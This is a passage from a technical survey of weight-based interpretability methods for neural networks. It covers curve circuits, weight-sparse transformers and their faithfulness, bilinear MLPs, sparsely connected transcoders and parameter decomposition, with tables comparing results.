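Here $\phi$ is the orientation of the line detector, $\theta$ is the orientation of the curve detector, and $\tau_\theta(p)$ is the direction of the curve at position $p$. The factor $g_\theta(p)$ is 1 on the curve and 0 elsewhere. A line along the curve gets a weight of 1, a line at 45 degrees to it gets 0, and a perpendicular line gets −1.

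Changing the angles in a rule like this generates every member of a family. The curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and its rotational symmetry reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. Without that symmetry, writing the weights by hand would hardly be practical.

The researchers compared the two sets of neurons by showing artificial curves to both. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of orientations and radii. This is harder than responding to one ideal curve, because the natural detectors respond to a wide range of radii, and their response weakens gradually as a curve turns away from their preferred orientation. They also respond to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tight, because a tight curve contains more orientations.

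The natural neurons respond to curves in photographs largely regardless of colour, brightness or surface pattern, but the artificial detectors didn't reproduce this robustness. The rebuild therefore supports the explanation of how the network detects a curve's shape, but leaves out part of how it finds that shape in a real image. Some of the missing part may depend on the long tail of small weights.

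A rebuild can reveal such omissions because the person doing it has to supply every missing part. For example, the simple rule above would make a curve detector respond less to small lines perpendicular to the curve, but Olah and colleagues found that these lines slightly excite the natural detectors. A general description such as "it adds up lines along the curve" could easily hide that mistake.

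The case is convincing because the rules describe the weights in InceptionV1 as well as matching the responses. Matching responses alone wouldn't establish the mechanism. A complete rebuild would be far more work for most language-model features, but we can do a partial one by keeping only the connections named in the reading and replacing the other inputs with their averages. We can then check how well the resulting activations match the real ones on new text.

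### What a report should state

A report should include failed predictions, because readers can learn more from one than from a list of successful examples. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis models would reproduce an illusion in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern. Only three models met the criterion for each version of the pattern, and none met it for both.

A report of a weight-based reading should state:

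- which feature and layer it concerns, which dictionary the feature comes from, and how much of that layer the dictionary fails to reconstruct
- how the researchers calculated the connections, and what they ignored or held fixed, such as normalisation and attention
- how they selected the connections, and what share of the target's input the selected ones explain on typical inputs
- how they labelled the upstream features, and whether they had already seen examples that activate the target
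- what they predicted before each test, including what should *not* change, and which predictions failed
- whether they intervened on the original model or on one with transcoders in place
- what replaced any removed signal, how strong each intervention was, and whether they chose these settings on separate inputs
- how large the effect was on the target feature as well as on the final output, compared with removing random features of similar size and activity

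## Using models whose weights are easier to read

Researchers need many of these checks only because ordinary training doesn't reward readable weights. They have tried four ways to make weights easier to read. Weight-sparse training and bilinear MLPs change the model, so researchers have to train it from scratch. With sparsely connected transcoders and parameter decomposition, they leave the model unchanged and look for a simpler description of it.

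### Forcing most weights to zero

A weight that is exactly zero can't interfere with anything. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and allowed only a small share of their weights to be non-zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model, in which all the weights could be non-zero, and gradually lowered the share they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron in the resulting models reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many coordinates.

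To measure readability, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when everything outside it was replaced with its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, or non-zero weights. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

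Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. If the total number of parameters stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the same work, treats the special training as a drawback worth accepting because it guarantees sparse connections without interference weights.

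### A circuit with nine connections

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely:

1. The first MLP turns the embedding of the opening quote into two signals. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
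2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the second signal to the last token, where it raises the logit of the matching quote.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could work out this circuit without starting from the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether to close one list or two. Its six channels have 283 edges, and components they left out of their description add another 1,217.

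The list circuit let researchers predict the model's mistakes. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head closes two lists if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so the model gets both cases right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close only one list. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make it close two lists when only one is open. The full model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

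Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every sublayer. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

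### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on all three tasks, though less consistently on one. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models did and found four kinds of failure.

- **Circuits for nonsense.** One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.
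- **Missing attention.** In the full model, a head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token, which worked only because the remaining value nodes were almost silent except on names.
- **Changed roles.** One node in a pruned circuit indicated the gender of the first name in the sentence. In the full model, its activation on the last token didn't depend on that name.
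- **The wrong rule.** For prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", Drori pruned using only pairs of names with opposite genders. A circuit can then succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those had found only the second rule.

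Some of this may come from Drori's settings. Drori replaced removed activations with zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful but larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Pruning also shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation amplifies whatever is left. Preventing this made the circuits much larger, and it improved their behaviour on new prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

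Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The list circuit is better supported than most because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. But a circuit's small size and low loss are not enough to show that it explains the unpruned model, even when every part has a sensible label.

### What a single weight is for

We can avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated this for weights in MLP layers. They set a weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write short Python functions that pick out those tokens. For one weight, the best function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

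Scoring a function takes two tests. One removes the weight on every token except those where the function returns true, and the other removes it on every token except those where the function returns false. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If keeping it only where the function is true gives a loss of 2.001, those tokens account for 90% of the effect. If keeping it only where the function is false gives a loss of 2.008, those tokens account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A function passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a function that was almost always true could account for most of the effect while explaining nothing.

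The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The last column is for the strictest test, which requires a reliably high average over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
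| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The model from Gao and colleagues was trained on code, which may be easier to describe with rules about tokens. According to the abstract, 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights are interpretable, which is higher than the share that passes the strictest test. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

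Even in the best model, most non-zero weights had no reliable description. Some of them probably have a role that the functions can't express. For example, a rule about nearby tokens can't easily capture the condition "inside an open string". Such a rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Where the method works, it can correct the label of a whole neuron. One neuron in the code model is active mostly on numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The descriptions of those weights distinguish between numbers with one, two and three digits, so the neuron combines several rules that are narrower than the label "detects digits" suggests.

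### Replacing the non-linearity with a product

The gated MLPs described earlier multiply two dot products after passing one of them through a non-linear function. A bilinear MLP leaves that function out. Sharkey proposed in 2023 that this would make the layer easier to interpret, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) showed how to break such a layer down into eigenvectors. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed the method and tried it on images and text.

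The layer computes $P\,[(W\mathbf{x}) \odot (V\mathbf{x})]$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If a later feature reads the output with the encoder vector $\mathbf{e}$, the layer contributes

$$h = \mathbf{e} \cdot P\,[(W\mathbf{x}) \odot (V\mathbf{x})] = \mathbf{x}^{\top} Q\, \mathbf{x}, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (P^{\top}\mathbf{e})_a \left(\mathbf{w}_a\mathbf{v}_a^{\top} + \mathbf{v}_a\mathbf{w}_a^{\top}\right)$$

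where $\mathbf{w}_a$ and $\mathbf{v}_a$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ for neuron $a$. The matrix $Q$ contains only weights, and it describes how every *pair* of inputs affects the feature. There is no approximation and no need to know which neurons are active, which is what blocks the calculation in an ordinary MLP.

A large table of pairs is hard to read, but $Q$ is symmetric, so we can rewrite it using perpendicular eigenvectors $\mathbf{q}_i$ and their eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

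$$h = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})^2$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue determines whether the pattern excites or inhibits the feature, and how strongly. Suppose a feature computes $x_1 x_2$, so it needs both inputs. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

For inputs of 2 and 3, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. The first pattern is "both inputs together" and the second is "one without the other". Because of the square, an input that matches the negative of a pattern has the same effect as one that matches the pattern, so a picture of an eigenvector can be read as either the pattern or its negative.

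In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues per digit were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two detected the bottom part. Keeping just a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of networks trained from different random starts had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Pictures of the eigenvectors also showed overfitting in networks trained without added noise, which relied on a few odd pixels near the edge.

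A harder test was a public challenge to find the hidden rule a classifier had learned. The rule was whether an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the picture. They didn't need the dataset or a hint, but they had to change the architecture because the method doesn't work on the original network.

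Language models are harder to read this way because their inputs and outputs need labels too. Pearce and colleagues used SAE features at both ends and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word after "not". With a dictionary of 16,384 input features, there are about 134 million different pairs for each output feature, so most of the earlier problems with selection and interference remain. The SAE features used to label the weights are also approximate, even though the weights themselves are exact.

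Bilinear layers reduce training efficiency much less than weight sparsity does. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reached the same loss as SwiGLU, a common gated layer, when trained for the same time, but a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a modified activation function to close this gap while keeping the readable structure. The larger obstacle is that almost nobody deploys bilinear models. As *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out, gated layers are still the default, so anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch.

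*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the idea to attention by replacing a head's softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. It cites earlier work in which transformers made of such parts performed about as well as standard ones. The weights would then also show how a head chooses where to attend. However, each of the two patterns multiplies two copies of the input, and the value adds a fifth, so one attention layer is a polynomial of degree 5. Following it with a bilinear MLP gives degree 10, and a second pair of layers gives degree 100. The formula for a deep feature would still be exact, but it would be too complex to read.

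### Transcoders with a limited number of connections

The virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder connect each feature to nearly everything upstream. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a 2025 post, Drori trained the dictionary and its connections together. Each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ gets a switch $M_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1 and stays the same for every input. Leaving out constants, a feature's pre-activation is then

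$$h_j = \sum_i M_{ij}\, V_{ij}\, f_i$$

Training penalises the number of switches that are on, so a connection stays on only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. This should remove most interference weights but keep useful inhibition. Filters based on joint activity can't do both. To keep the features close to the original model, Drori also ran the dictionaries the usual way, on the model's real activations, and penalised differences between the two results. Attention scores and normalisation factors come from the original model, and every feature has an unrestricted connection to the residual stream at the start of layer 0.

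Drori tried this on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model. More connections gave better reconstructions, but the error stayed high even with no limit on connections, partly because errors in early layers affect every later layer and partly because many features stopped activating during training. The ordinary dictionaries Drori trained for comparison also had features that stopped activating.

Many of the connections made sense. For example, a feature for the education sections of biographies traced back to features for words such as "university" and "faculty". Others didn't make sense, such as a link from a feature for words after "digital" and "visual" to one for whatever follows the letter "y". A feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 upstream connections, most of which seemed to come from features for "of" in different contexts. The dictionary had still split one useful feature into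 dozens, despite the limit on connections.

Drori doubts that these connections are more informative than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary, but didn't have time to check. The method also needs a switch for every possible connection, so its memory use grows with the square of both the dictionary size and the number of layers. One suggestion for reducing memory use is to keep only about 1,000 candidates per feature, chosen by which features are active together. This could again discard a perfect inhibitor before training.

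Counting connections can also be misleading, because a dictionary can look sparser just by having more inactive features. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for the sparsity of connections between SAEs, describes this problem and introduces a design in which later SAEs reuse the features of earlier ones. In that design, 55–75% of the features active at a layer came from previous layers, so a direct link to the original feature could replace many connections between copies of it.

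### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition tries to write a network's weights, rather than its activations, as a sum of simple parts, with only a few needed on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each part was a full set of weights for the network, so storing one took as much memory as storing the entire model. Training required the parts to add up to the original weights and used attributions to select the few that mattered on each input.

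Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper and less sensitive to its settings. They split each weight matrix into subcomponents of the simplest possible kind:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\, \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes along another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can represent features in superposition. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then removes random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents and requires the output to stay nearly the same.

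Removing subcomponents in many combinations matters because their effects can cancel. If subcomponent A adds 1 to a logit and B subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, so testing them only together could lead us to treat both as unimportant. Removing just one shifts the logit by 1, which shows that it has an effect. A commenter on Drori's critique suggested that pruned circuits go wrong in the same way, by deleting sets of nodes that cancel to produce the desired answer.

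*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to small transformers, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied a stronger version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. This version searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to remove, in addition to removing them at random. It split 24 matrices into 9,972 subcomponents that the model uses at least once, and the model uses an average of 205 of them at each token.

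How well those 205 reproduce the model depends on what happens to the rest. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

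The parts add up to nearly the whole model, but the few that supposedly matter on each input leave out a good deal. The decomposition also withstands only a limited attack. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps. The researchers argue that complete resistance wouldn't be desirable, but they don't claim to know how much resistance is enough.

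When each method used its standard training, the decomposition predicted better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, although the transcoders did worse on objectives they hadn't trained for. The researchers also used the subcomponents to hand-edit the weights behind the model's predictions about emotions, and the edits had predictable effects.

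Each subcomponent is part of the model's real weights, which avoids the risk that a transcoder learns different steps from the model's. MLPs are still difficult because the model's own neurons lie between the subcomponents of an MLP's first matrix and those of its second. The researchers had to calculate attributions on particular prompts to trace circuits. The objection that overlapping features may not have weights that add up also still applies.

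### Comparing the four

| Method | Works on an existing model? | How faithful is it? | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | No, except through experimental bridges | Every weight is real, but pruned circuits can be wrong | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Bilinear MLPs | No | Exact for each layer, but SAE labels add error | Small language models |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | Yes | High reconstruction error, with attention taken from the original | Pythia-70m |
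| Parameter decomposition | Yes | Parts nearly add up to the model, but the few used per input lose accuracy | 67 million parameters |

For an existing model, parameter decomposition has stronger evidence than sparsely connected transcoders, because it covers attention as well as MLPs and its tests include a search for damaging combinations. Sparsely connected transcoders come closer to showing how a network builds a feature, since they give a fixed list of upstream causes for each one, but the results so far are too rough to rely on. Someone free to train a small model could use bilinear layers with little loss of performance, or weight sparsity if they care more about short circuits than capability.

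None of these methods has been used on a model close to the size of a current frontier model. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse models will still help indirectly, by showing which motifs to look for in dense ones. They propose a series of readable models up to the capability of GPT-3. The motifs will carry over only if sparse and dense models learn the same circuits, and the evidence for that is thin: both kinds of model do well and badly at predicting roughly the same tokens, and both miscount brackets in long lists.
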